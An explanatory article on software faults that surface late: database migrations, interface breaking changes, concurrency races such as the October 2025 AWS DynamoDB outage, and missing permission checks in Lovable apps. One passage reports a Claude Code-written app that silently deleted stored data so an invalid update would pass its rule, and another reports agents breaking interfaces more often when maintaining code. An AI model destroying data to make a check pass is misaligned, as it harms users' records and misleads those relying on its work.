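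4. Remove the old column once no program uses it.

Until the last step, the developers can go back to the old column if something breaks, unless the shop has already issued an order number too large for it. A migration that starts close to the limit therefore has little room for mistakes. The shop also has to repeat the steps in every other table that stores order numbers, as GitHub's lookup table illustrates.

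The copying can itself cause an outage. On 4 May 2026, a routine migration of a large GitHub table had been running for hours without trouble when traffic rose towards its weekly peak. Together, the migration and the traffic used up the available database connections, and users saw errors and delays for about an hour. GitHub now plans to slow migrations down as load rises and to pause them automatically. Three days later, another large migration, part of the recovery from an earlier incident, made some database copies fall behind. Safeguards then restricted writes, and GitHub's own coding agents started late or not at all for about two hours. Caution about schema changes is understandable in a system that large, but the table gains more rows to copy each year the change is postponed.

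### How to find the faults sooner

The simplest early warning for keys is an alarm based on how much of the range has been used. A warning at 70%, like GitHub's, gives almost 18 years' notice at a constant 100,000 rows a day. If the rate doubles every year, it gives six months. An alarm that uses recent growth to project when the range will run out would be more useful than one that reports a percentage, provided it also covers foreign keys and lookup tables.

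Tests can also use the kinds of data the system may meet later. Besides setting the key counter just below its limit, a developer can register the same email address in two simultaneous requests, place an order during the hour that repeats when the clocks go back in October, and charge half of £2.01. A copy of the real data helps with cases nobody has thought of, because it contains whatever duplicates and odd values have already built up.

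A trial migration also needs to resemble production. Basecamp's staging test confirmed that the new column type worked, but it did not show staff that the conversion would take three hours or that a replica would be unable to catch up. A full-size rehearsal with replicas and live updates could have revealed both problems.

Tests cannot find a fact that nobody decided to record. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* recommends starting from the questions that users expect to ask later and designing the schema to answer them, though somebody still has to predict those questions.

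### Schemas and database code written by AI models

AI models can avoid several of these faults, but whether they do depends heavily on what the request mentions. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, gave 50 programming tasks to models from five companies. Each model did every task twice, once from the request alone and once with a 267-word specification placed before the request. Among other rules, the specification required exact decimals or whole cents for money and a time zone for every time value. Automated checks then searched the code for violations.

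Without the specification, 31 of the 50 programs for one set of date and time tasks used times with no zone, compared with 5 when it was included. No model made this mistake on two other tasks that were mainly about time zones, even without the specification. For money, the checks found 66 faults in 60 programs without the specification and 8 with it, counting up to two per program. Dhuri wrote both the specification and the checks, and some of the improvement could come from the longer prompt. The study examined code rather than schemas, though a program that calculates with binary fractions may well store them. Even so, the models could clearly write the safer form, but often did not when the prompt did not ask for it.

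Rules about valid data were harder. Kalumin and Deshpande gave two models a schema and asked for commands to add or change rows. Six rules applied to the data but did not appear in the schema, such as a ban on reusing an email address in related tables and a limit of five students per adviser. In all 60 trials where the models were not told the rules, they wrote commands with no checks. This is unsurprising, since no one could guess a limit of five from the schema.

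The result with the rules stated is more worrying. Of 60 responses, four still had no check and one was empty. In 40, a forbidden change had no effect and raised no error, so the calling program could easily miss the failure. The other 15 raised an error, but some of their checks could fail when two commands ran at once. Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the database should enforce such rules itself. Many current databases cannot easily do so when a rule spans several tables.

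The quality of a whole schema also depends on the request. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to design schemas from human-written requirements and compared the results with reference designs. They scored foreign keys by F1, which combines the share of a model's keys that were correct with the share of the correct keys it found, where 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.27. When one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, worked instead from detailed descriptions that a model had written from the finished schemas, its score on one collection rose from 0.228 to 0.909.

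The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A foreign key counted only if every table and column name matched, even though a different design can be equally sound. But the size of the rise suggests that the requirements left out much of the structure. People who commission a program seldom write down which facts must be unique or how tables relate, so a model has to fill in those details.

Better requirements may not be enough, however. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) tested models on 3,275 examples of normalization, which means splitting tables so that each fact is stored only once. The models had trouble working out which facts depend on which others, splitting the tables accordingly and restoring the links between them. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a single case that went better. The application's nine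 tables were all correctly linked, and all but the table of excursions had a rule against duplicates in the real-world data.

The first version of a schema is the easy part because it has no old rows to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper on programs that people build by describing them to an AI model, lists incomplete schema changes among the common faults. Updating one part of the code for a schema change but not the others can crash the program or corrupt its data. The paper does not measure how often this happens. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), agents extend their own web applications over ten requests. Each request supplies the data that its tests need, so the benchmark does not specifically test whether users' older records survive.

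*From (Elementary) Mathematical Data Model Schemas to Safe Blazor Web Applications* (2026) describes an application that Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote to store data about people. The testers recorded a daughter born in 2021 to a woman whose birth year was unknown, then entered the mother's birth year as 1000. The application should have rejected the change, but it silently deleted stored data about the daughter's mother, so that the impossible year no longer broke any rule, and saved the update. A test that checked only whether the save succeeded would have passed.

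## Public interfaces: failures that appear in other people's programs

A company can search its own code for everything that reads a database column, but it can't search the programs that outsiders have written against its public interface. It may learn what those programs rely on only when it changes something and the outsiders complain.

A public interface can belong to a web service, such as the one couriers use to look up the shop's orders, or to a library, a package of code that other developers build into their own programs. The programs that use an interface are its clients. A breaking change is one that stops a client from working, even if all the provider's tests still pass.

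### How an interface becomes fixed

Documentation usually covers the names of requests, their inputs and their results, but users also rely on undocumented behavior they observe. Suppose the shop's interface returns orders oldest first because the database stores them that way. One courier's developer notices this and doesn't sort the list. Another writes a program that looks for the words "not found" in an error message. An accountant's program looks up thousands of orders one at a time, which is practical only while each reply takes a few hundredths of a second. The shop promised none of this, but its developers will break somebody's program if they change the order, reword the message or add a slow security check.

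Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour they can observe, whatever the provider promised. Wright had spent years working on Google's core C++ libraries, where even the simplest change caused failures in some distant system.

The law is a rule of thumb, but basic probability supports it. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of relying on some accidental behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1% for ten users and over 99% for 5,000.

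Google's *AIP-180 Backwards compatibility*, a set of rules for interface designers, forbids changes to visible behaviour that are likely to break reasonable code, even if that behaviour is undocumented. For example, a service that has always left a field out of its replies when the field holds its default value must keep doing so, because a client may attach meaning to the field's absence. Google concedes that designers need judgement, since a broad enough reading of the rule would prevent any change.

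### A list that outgrows its interface

The shop's developers give couriers a request that returns all their undelivered orders. At launch, no courier has more than a dozen. A developer at a small courier writes a program that sends the request each morning and prints a label for each order in the reply. Every reply is complete, so the developer never considers that orders could be missing.

Three years later, the largest courier has 20,000 open orders. Listing them takes most of a minute, and some requests fail. The shop's developers add paging. A reply now contains the first 50 orders and a token, which the client sends back to get the next 50. An old test that creates three orders and expects three still passes. So does a new test that creates 120 orders and collects them in three pages.

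The next morning the small courier has 75 open orders. Its program sends the usual request, receives a valid reply with 50 orders and prints 50 labels. It has no code to handle the token, so the other 25 parcels stay in the warehouse. Neither company's software reports an error, and the courier finds out when customers start to ring.

The 75 and the 50 come from Google's *AIP-158 Pagination*, which explains why adding paging later is a breaking change. A page size of 100 would only postpone the failure until the courier had more than 100 open orders. Google therefore requires paging from the start in any interface that returns a collection, and MongoDB, a database company, has the same rule. In the first version, the server may simply fetch the whole list and cut it into pages, as long as the default page size is finite.

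Even if the service pages its results from the start, a courier's developer who tests with three orders can still forget the page token and discover the mistake at order 51. A test version of the service with two orders per page would reveal it on the first day.

### Waiting for the change, then for the upgrade

The delay before such a failure is the time until the provider needs the change plus the time until a user receives it. The shop needed the change after three years, and users received it within one night because the shop runs the service itself and changes it for everyone at once. A courier with 30 open orders would notice nothing until its business grew.

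With a library, the second wait can be much longer, because developers keep the version they have until they choose to upgrade. *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository* (Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser, 2017) measured this lag in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. It counted the newer versions of a library that already existed when a project was released using an older one. The median lag was zero, but at the 90th percentile, projects were two minor versions or five patch versions behind. Minor versions appeared 76 days apart on average, so two of them take about five months.

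Those figures describe projects at release, when their developers were paying attention. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that users commonly keep outdated versions in production.

Fear of breakage explains little of the lag in the Maven data. The correlation between the number of breaking changes in newer versions and the number of versions a project was behind never exceeded 0.15. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest that users may not know in advance which releases will break their programs.

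Users who upgrade quickly may report a break within days, giving the provider its first feedback, but those who upgrade slowly may not encounter it until a year later. By then, newer users may rely on the new behaviour, so restoring the old behaviour would break their programs.

### What version numbers promise

Since providers can't consult every user, many signal the risk of an upgrade through the version number. Under semantic versioning, a version such as 4.2.1 consists of a major, a minor, and a patch number, in that order. The provider raises the major number for a breaking change, the minor number for a compatible addition, and the patch number for a compatible bug fix. Package managers, the tools that download libraries, rely on these numbers to determine whether an upgrade is safe.

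Raemaekers and colleagues checked whether libraries followed semantic versioning, which reserves incompatible changes for major releases, using a 2011 snapshot of Maven Central with 22,205 libraries. They used a tool to compare the public interfaces of successive releases and list incompatible changes, such as the removal of a function. Of 80,589 releases, 30% contained at least one such change. The share was about 36% for both major and minor releases, and 24% for patch releases. Many of these releases were older than the convention, which dates from around 2010, so their developers were not necessarily breaking a promise.

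To estimate the harm, the researchers inserted breaking changes one at a time into the old version of a library and recompiled the programs that used it. The changes caused 11.1 million compilation errors, or about 19 per change. The whole analysis ran on 100 computers for about 20 days.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study with a more accurate comparison tool and data up to 2018. Among 119,879 upgrades, they found breaking changes in 62% of major releases, 38% of minor ones and 15% of patches. The version number is therefore somewhat informative, but a poor guarantee of compatibility. Practice also improved, as the share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

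The replication's estimate of harm was much lower. In a random sample of 15,701 cases in which a client could upgrade a library, 7.9% of the clients would have broken.

### Why the replication found less harm

Better habits explain little of this difference. Ochoa and colleagues applied their method to the original collection and still found that only 9.5% of clients would have broken.

Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. Raemaekers and colleagues added up errors. They tried each version of a library against every later version, repeating this for every version of each client, so removing one popular function could add to the total many times. Ochoa and colleagues asked whether a client would break at its next upgrade. Where several versions of a client used the same library version, they kept only the latest. They also ignored libraries that no outside project used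 and parts of an interface that its developers had marked as unstable.

Inserting changes one at a time may have inflated the original total. Renaming a function, for example, usually requires matching edits elsewhere in the library, and without them the compiler reports errors that a real upgrade would not cause.

Both results can be true because a few clients can have a large number of errors. Most clients are unaffected because they don't use the part that changed, but those that do usually break. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) reports a similar result for Go, where 96.9% of the breaking changes in minor and patch releases affected no client program.

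The small risk in each upgrade adds up across a program's libraries. Ochoa and colleagues put the risk at 5.0% for a patch release. If a program uses 30 libraries and its developers install one patch release of each, the chance that at least one breaks the program is 79%, assuming the breaks are independent.

The newest figures come from *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026) and cover Rust, whose package manager interprets version numbers strictly. Hassnain drew 450 releases at random, each from a different library, and ran an interface checker on the 305 it could handle. After reading the code behind every warning, Hassnain confirmed breaking changes in 14.9% of minor releases and 8.7% of patches. The sample is small, so the true rate for minor releases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

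All these studies compare the visible form of interfaces, so they would miss the shop's paging change, which only adds an optional token and page size. Changes in behaviour like this one may be the larger problem. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study of npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, in which behavioural changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked. That count leaves out accidental breaks that the maintainers didn't notice.

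### Breaking changes made by coding agents

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting) with those of human developers. The sample came from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests, and was limited to five kinds of task in Python projects with at least 100 stars. It contained 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by humans. The researchers reconstructed the code before and after each edit and searched for 17 patterns, such as a missing function or an altered parameter.

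Agents made a potentially breaking change in 3.45% of file edits, against 7.40% for humans. The result depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

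Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer when building software but riskier when maintaining it. The researchers class performance work as building, but agents also did worse than humans on it. A simpler reading is that agents broke fewer interfaces when adding or fixing something and more when reworking code that already ran.

The agent's feedback loop could plausibly explain this, although the study didn't test that explanation. An agent that renames a function can find and update every call to it in the project, then see the tests pass. But neither its search nor the tests cover calls from other people's programs. A human maintainer, though, may remember the complaints after the last rename.

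The overall comparison is less certain than the two headline percentages make it look. Human pull requests averaged about 36 file edits each and the agents' about five, so a few large reorganisations could have raised the human rate considerably. The word "potentially" also matters, because renaming a function in an application that nobody else builds on harms no one. The method also cannot detect changes in behaviour, so it would have counted an agent's change as safe even if it added paging to the shop's interface.

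The agents studied are also old. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) places the agent pull requests in AIDev between December 2024 and July 2025. Newer models may break interfaces less often, but an agent that cannot see outside callers still has to infer that they exist.

### Finding the breaks before users do

The easiest safeguard is to compare the old and new interfaces automatically before each release. *BreakBot* (2021) describes a tool that also tells maintainers which clients use the parts they are about to break. Comparison works well for finding missing functions and altered types, but Chen and colleagues found that the 43 detection methods they reviewed had limited success detecting changes in behaviour. For example, *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) describes a Java function that originally gave each caller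 its own copy of an internal list. A later version changed this, and a program that had safely edited its copy could then fail even though it still called the function in the same way.

Catching such changes requires running the code. Before releasing a new version, a library's developers can download public programs that depend on it and run those programs' tests against the new version. *Who Broke Me?* lists several tools for this. One of them, Gilesi, records the inputs and outputs of every call to the library during the clients' tests and compares the records for the two versions, so it can reveal differences that no test was written to check. The method misses private programs and depends on how thorough the clients' tests are. If the small courier's developer tested with three orders, those tests would have passed with paging in place.

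Users can also contribute tests to the provider. The courier could have sent the shop a test that creates 75 orders and expects 75 in the reply. That test would have failed the day the developers wrote the paging code. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (Zaki and Cadar, 2025) gives evidence that providers need such help. The study examined 21 C libraries and 3,061 client programs, and found that library developers did not concentrate their tests on the functions clients used most. In LMDB, a small database library, 45% of the functions were used by clients but never run by the library's own tests. Adding the clients' tests improved LMDB's coverage, the share of code that tests run, by 14.7%.

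Coverage shows only that a test ran a line, not that it checked the result. Users can contribute tests only for behavior they know they rely on, and the courier's developer had never thought about whether the list was complete. Accepting a contributed test also commits the provider to preserving accidental behavior.

A provider can instead release a trial version before promising stability. Raemaekers and colleagues recount that the developers of JUnit, a testing library for Java, included breaking changes in a trial release of version 4.12. After users complained, the developers reversed the changes in the next trial release. Semantic versioning also has a formal trial period, since versions that begin with zero, such as 0.4.5, carry no promise of stability.

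People build on trial versions as if they were finished. Ochoa and colleagues found that upgrades between 0.x versions would break 16.8% of clients, more than major releases did. In Rust, according to Hassnain, libraries that have never reached version 1.0 account for 62% of all downloads. Rust's package manager limits the damage by treating a step from 0.4 to 0.5 as a breaking change, and only 2.2% of the dependencies between libraries would have accepted such a release automatically. But users still have to adapt their programs when they upgrade, so lock-in grows during the trial stage too.

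A trial also has to last long enough for the conditions that trigger the failure to occur. If each courier had only a dozen orders, the shop could have collected careful feedback for six months and would still have had no reason to add paging.

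## Concurrency: failures that depend on timing

A courier's developer could have exposed the paging fault with 51 test orders. Tests miss other faults even with the right data, because those faults also require two operations to happen in an unlucky order.

Suppose the web shop has one mug left. To sell it, the server reads the stock level, finds a 1 and writes a 0. If two customers pay at nearly the same moment, the server may read the 1 for both of them before it writes the 0 for either. Both customers then receive a confirmation, but the warehouse has only one mug. A test in which the second customer tries to buy the mug after the first purchase has finished will pass every time.

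### Four concurrency models

Developers usually decide early how simultaneous operations will share data. There are four common arrangements, and each rules out some failures but not others.

Threads are sequences of instructions that run at the same time in one program. They can share memory and use locks to coordinate, since only one thread can hold a lock at a time. If every purchase holds the lock from the read to the write, the shop cannot sell the mug twice. But one piece of code that skips the lock removes this protection. Two threads can also deadlock, meaning that each holds a lock the other needs and both wait forever.

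With message passing, each piece of data belongs to one thread, and other threads send that thread requests, so no two threads touch the same memory at once. A thread may still wait for a message that never comes. A shop can also oversell if checking how many items are left and subtracting one are separate requests.

A single event loop runs on one thread. The thread works on an event until it has to wait for something, such as a reply from the bank, and then turns to another event. Other events can't interrupt the code between two waits. But if the shop reads the stock count, waits for the bank and then writes the new count, a second purchase can run during the wait.

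A database transaction groups several reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Under the strictest setting, serializable isolation, the result must match what running the transactions one at a time, in some order, would produce. Weaker settings allow certain conflicts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computer systems, cites one of these, write skew, as a reason a read followed by a separate write is unsafe. For example, two managers each check that the other's warehouse is open and then close their own. Each changes a different row, so the database detects no conflict, and both warehouses end up closed. No isolation setting covers actions outside the database, such as charging a card.

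The model is hard to change later because code throughout the program relies on its guarantees. A shop built on one event loop may contain hundreds of functions that rely on nothing else changing a value between two lines. When business grows, the developers start four copies on four servers. Each copy still does one thing at a time, but all four use the same database, so purchases can now overlap at points in the code where they could not before. The purchase code has not changed, and its tests still pass because they start only one copy.

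### Why a test tries so few orderings

Two threads of ten steps each perform 20 steps in total. An ordering is a choice of which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first thread, so the number of orderings is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

A third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. Each run of a test tries one ordering.

Each purchase of the mug has two steps, a read and a write, so two purchases have six possible orderings. In four of them, the server sells the mug twice. Tests can still miss the fault because the orderings are far from equally likely. If the server writes one millisecond after it reads, and the test sends the second purchase ten milliseconds after the first, every run gets a safe ordering. During a sale, hundreds of customers may press the button in the same second, so their purchases can overlap.

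### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault of this kind disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the disruption to a "latent race condition" in the software that directs traffic to DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

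Two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A planner monitored the load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and regularly wrote a plan of how much traffic each load balancer should receive. An enactor then copied the plan into the DNS records. AWS ran three enactors in separate locations in the Northern Virginia region, all doing the same work, so that updates would continue if one location failed.

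Before an enactor began, it checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated DynamoDB's endpoints (the names programs connect to) one by one. If another enactor was busy with an endpoint, it waited and tried again. The pass was normally quick, so the result of the check still held at the end.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the delay in a talk, of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript. The team expected the enactors to lose out to one another about equally often. That night, one enactor lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With invented plan numbers like those in Howard's talk, the failure went as follows:

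1. The slow enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, and starts work.
2. The planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. A second enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint, then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145.
4. The slow enactor reaches the main regional endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110, which leaves the endpoint with no addresses.

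From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, anyone who looked up the endpoint received an empty answer, and new connections to DynamoDB failed.

The next plan should soon have repaired the record. But each update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that staff could return to it in an emergency. According to Kazuya's transcript, the code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Every enactor's update therefore failed, which prevented recovery. Howard thought the outage would otherwise have ended very quickly.

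Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m., but many of their repair tools relied on the enactors. They restored the records at 2:25. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 because their systems had stored the old DNS answer.

### The collapse of the EC2 lease system

The disruption continued after AWS repaired DynamoDB. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has a management system that holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server's state every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

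When DynamoDB came back at 2:25, the management system tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The system was making no progress even though the original cause was gone, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management servers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical server had a lease.

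Network settings then became backlogged, so new machines started but could not yet communicate, and automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after DynamoDB. A shorter DynamoDB outage would presumably have left fewer leases to renew and might not have caused the collapse. AWS already tested its systems at large scale and is now adding tests of lease recovery.

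### A check separated from the act it protects

The enactors and the mug shop were both designed to check a condition first and act on it later. The result of the check is correct at first but wrong by the time the program acts. The usual remedy is to make the check part of the action. For example, a single database command can subtract one from the stock only if it is above zero, which leaves no gap for a second purchase. The general form is compare-and-swap, which writes a new value only if the current value is still the expected one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* lists several versions, including one that DynamoDB offers to its own customers.

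The enactors already made conditional updates. According to Kazuya's transcript, an enactor began each batch of DNS changes by deleting and recreating a lock record, and the whole batch failed unless the enactor still held the lock. This check confirmed that the right enactor was writing, but not that its plan was still new. Each endpoint had its own lock, while the freshness check was meant to cover the entire pass. The team had considered a lock across all endpoints but decided against it to keep the system simple.

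The designers had also accepted that an older plan might sometimes replace a newer one, since the next update would correct it. That was reasonable as long as the older plan still existed. But the clean-up deleted plans by age and apparently did not prevent an endpoint from switching to a plan while it was being deleted.

By Howard's account, the team built a mathematical model of the original design after the outage and found it correct, but the code had drifted from that design in small details. The outage therefore involved slips as well as decisions, though the choice to have three enactors compete for separate locks allowed those slips to do harm.

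Neither AWS nor Howard says when the faulty code went into use, so the feedback delay is unknown. The trigger depended partly on how busy the system was. Howard noted that most new plans dealt with routine capacity changes that could have waited, and that with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced. AWS ran the same automation in every region and switched it off worldwide until it had a fix.

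### Concurrency bugs in Go programs

*Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines 171 fixed bugs in six widely used programs, including the container systems Docker and Kubernetes. The designers of the Go programming language encourage message passing because they believe it causes fewer errors than shared memory.

The bugs only partly support that belief. In 85 of them, part of the program got stuck, and message-passing errors caused 58% of these. In the other 86, everything kept running but misbehaved, and shared-memory errors caused about 80% of these. The programs used shared-memory operations more often than messages, so message passing was even more likely to leave a program stuck than the 58% suggests. Developers who switch from one model to the other may mainly exchange one kind of failure for another.

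In one Kubernetes bug, a parent thread started a child thread to handle a request, then waited for either the child's result or a time limit. The child could send its result only if the parent was there to receive it. If the time limit came first, the parent stopped waiting and the child was stuck forever. Any test in which the child finished before the time limit would have passed. The developers fixed the bug by changing one line to give the message channel room for one unread result.

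Tu and colleagues report that most of the bugs had long lifetimes, but they plot the lifetimes as a curve without giving an average. Users and developers reported the bugs shortly before they were fixed, so most of the delay passed before anyone noticed a problem. The six programs were all at most five years old, so none could have contained a bug as old as the 5.1-year average that Qu later found for race conditions in the Linux kernel.

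Later work has looked more at failures between machines, like the one at AWS. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 past bugs from 13 distributed systems, which run across several computers. Only 18% were data races, deadlocks and similar hazards. The largest group, at 32%, involved procedures for choosing a leader, copying data between machines or recovering from a failure. Yan and colleagues chose bugs that require reasoning across processes or timings, so these shares do not describe distributed-system bugs in general.

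### Tools that search for bad timings

The simplest way to test a suspected timing gap is to widen it. The shop's developer can pause the first purchase between the read and the write and start the second during the pause. Tu and colleagues sometimes added such pauses to reproduce bugs. This works well, but only for gaps that somebody has thought of.

Using a race detector takes less foresight. It watches a running program for data races, in which two threads use the same piece of memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing forces an order between them. It can report a race even when the run gives the right answer. Tu and colleagues ran 20 buggy programs 100 times each with Go's detector, which found 10 of the bugs. It reported six on every run, but the other four took around 100 runs. The researchers supplied the inputs known to trigger each bug, so the detector would probably find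 fewer during ordinary tests. Go's separate deadlock detector caught two of 21 bugs, partly because it reports a deadlock only when the entire program is stuck.

Many timing faults are not data races. If the shop takes a lock to read the stock, releases it, and takes it again to write, every memory access is protected, but the mug still sells twice. A memory race detector would also have been unlikely to catch the AWS fault, which involved DNS records and programs on different machines.

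Other tools set the timing by controlling which thread runs next. They try many orderings and record each one, so a developer can replay a failure exactly. Elastic's *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* describes how developers used one such tool, Fray, to reliably reproduce an intermittent failure in the search library Lucene.

Java PathFinder goes further and tries every ordering within set limits, which are necessary because the number of orderings grows so quickly. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used it in *CONCUR* to check small programs written by AI models, and restricted the number of threads and repetitions and the length of each run. They argue that a few threads are enough to expose a typical race on a shared counter. A check with such limits could easily miss a fault like the one at AWS, where one enactor had to fall many plans behind.

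Even a complete search finds only violations of the rules it checks. Huang and colleagues read 115 programs in which Java PathFinder had found no errors, and nine were wrong. Four of the nine passed the wrong variables during execution, which doesn't break any general rule about threads.

Deterministic simulation applies the same idea to a whole distributed system. Developers run all its machines inside one program, with an artificial clock and network, and let a random number generator choose the delays and crashes. Reusing the generator's starting number reproduces the run, and a simulated hour of waiting takes almost no real time. A simulation that could delay one enactor for dozens of plans might well have found the AWS race. But developers have to build the system with simulation in mind, and the simulated network or disk may behave better than the real one.

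A formal model is a mathematical description of a design. A program works through the states the model can reach and reports any that break a stated rule, such as "the plan in use always exists". DynamoDB's engineers used such models for other parts of their service but had none for the DNS automation. In Howard's view, a model might not have prevented the outage, because the design was correct and the code differed from it.

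The team then used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to compare the new model with the code that had been running. It found the differences that caused the race, along with others that were simplifications in the model, such as a fixed queue of plans where the real planner writes them continuously. Amazon Q was less reliable at identifying what had started the outage. The first failure it picked out from the logs was an effect of the fault and came more than a minute after the outage began.

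### Coding agents and concurrent code

Huang and colleagues gave 23 models 115 textbook-style problems that required several threads. GPT-5, the best of them, solved 77% at the first attempt and 91% when allowed three attempts. Its first attempts included six race conditions and two deadlocks. Across all the models, 23 programs avoided concurrency faults by using only one thread. The models wrote each program without running it, and stronger models have appeared since, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

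Passing tests is weak evidence that concurrent code is safe. Sonar's *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot* reports that concurrency bugs appeared in the Java code of every model it examined, and that they pass functional tests. Sonar found them with static analysis, which searches code for known patterns without running it. Sonar sells such tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the explanation is sound because ordinary tests do not control when each thread runs.

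Automated repair of concurrency bugs is harder to judge. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired only 15 non-deadlock bugs in five runs, fewer than either of two specialised repair tools. The paper also introduces a competing agent.

Yan and colleagues tested how much an agent's success depends on the evidence it receives. Ten models tried to repair each bug twice, once from a description of the symptom alone and once with short notes added that could include logs, crash traces or pointers to suspicious code. On the 31 hardest bugs, the notes raised the success rate from 31% to 50%. For concurrency hazards, it rose from 30% to 75%, the largest gain of any group. The hardest set included only four concurrency bugs, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction makes sense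 because a crash trace records timing that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

Accurate notes can also mislead. In one case, the notes showed that a disk had grown past 512 megabytes. Claude Opus 4.6 connected this with a default limit of the same size and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading storage code, but the fault was in a thread stuck sending data over the network.

The newest models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the lines responsible for 120 past failures in distributed systems, not all of them concurrency bugs. On average, GPT-6 Astra found 73% of the responsible blocks of code and Claude Opus 5.5 found 72%. GPT-6 Astra found 95% when the failure report named the faulty function but included no crash trace, and 66% when the report included neither. Reports of timing failures often include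 neither, because the person writing one may know only that two customers bought the same mug.

Agents also seldom recovered from a poor start. Of 80 successful runs that Jiang and colleagues traced, only nine ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that an agent often cannot run a quick test to check its diagnosis. Even when agents could run the system, they sometimes gave up on testing because they tried to reproduce the entire incident, when a small test of one suspected step would have been enough.

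## Security boundaries: failures that wait for an attacker

A missing permission check can go unnoticed for years because honest users have no reason to send a forbidden request, and most tests simulate honest users. Unlike a race condition, which is hard to reproduce even for someone who knows it is there, a missing check is easy to reproduce, since anyone who sends the forbidden request gets the same response every time.

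### Where a program checks permission

A program first establishes who a user is and then decides what that user may see or do. The web shop's server handles the first step but lets the browser decide whose orders to show, which makes the browser a trusted component even though the customer controls it.

Developers also decide what happens when no access rule applies. Suppose the shop adds a table of refund requests and the developer forgets to specify who may read it. If the system denies access by default, customers see an empty refund page, an ordinary test fails, and the developer adds the rule. If the system allows access by default, the page works, the test passes, and every customer can read everyone else's refund requests. Denying access by default turns the missing rule into a broken feature, which tests are good at catching.

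Tests are much worse at catching excess access than missing access, because developers write them from a list of features that users should have. Hardly anyone lists what users must not be able to do. If the shop has ten tables, four operations on each (read, add, change and delete) and four kinds of caller (staff, the customer a record belongs to, other customers, and people who have not signed in), there are 160 combinations to allow or deny. If 50 of them should succeed and the tests cover only those, any of the other 110 could also succeed without producing an error.

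### The Lovable case

Lovable is a Swedish company whose customers describe an app in plain language and have an AI model write it. In early 2025 these apps ran mainly in the visitor's browser and sent requests straight to a database, often one hosted by Supabase. Every visitor's browser received the same public credential, which was normal for Supabase. Protection came from row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. If a table had no such rules, anyone with the public credential could access all of it.

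Matt Palmer, who works at Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed on 20 March 2025 that a Lovable-built site exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day he and a colleague ran a script over 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of the projects, about one in ten, had inadequate rules, affecting 303 database addresses. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services.

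The script examined only home pages and never signed in, so it probably missed some exposed tables. It also could not distinguish tables that were public on purpose from those exposed by mistake, so some of the 303 may have been harmless.

An owner who tried one of these apps would have seen nothing wrong, because the app's own code requested only the rows it needed. The fault surfaced quickly because a competitor went looking. Lovable had launched in November 2024, so most of the apps were probably only a few months old when Palmer found the fault.

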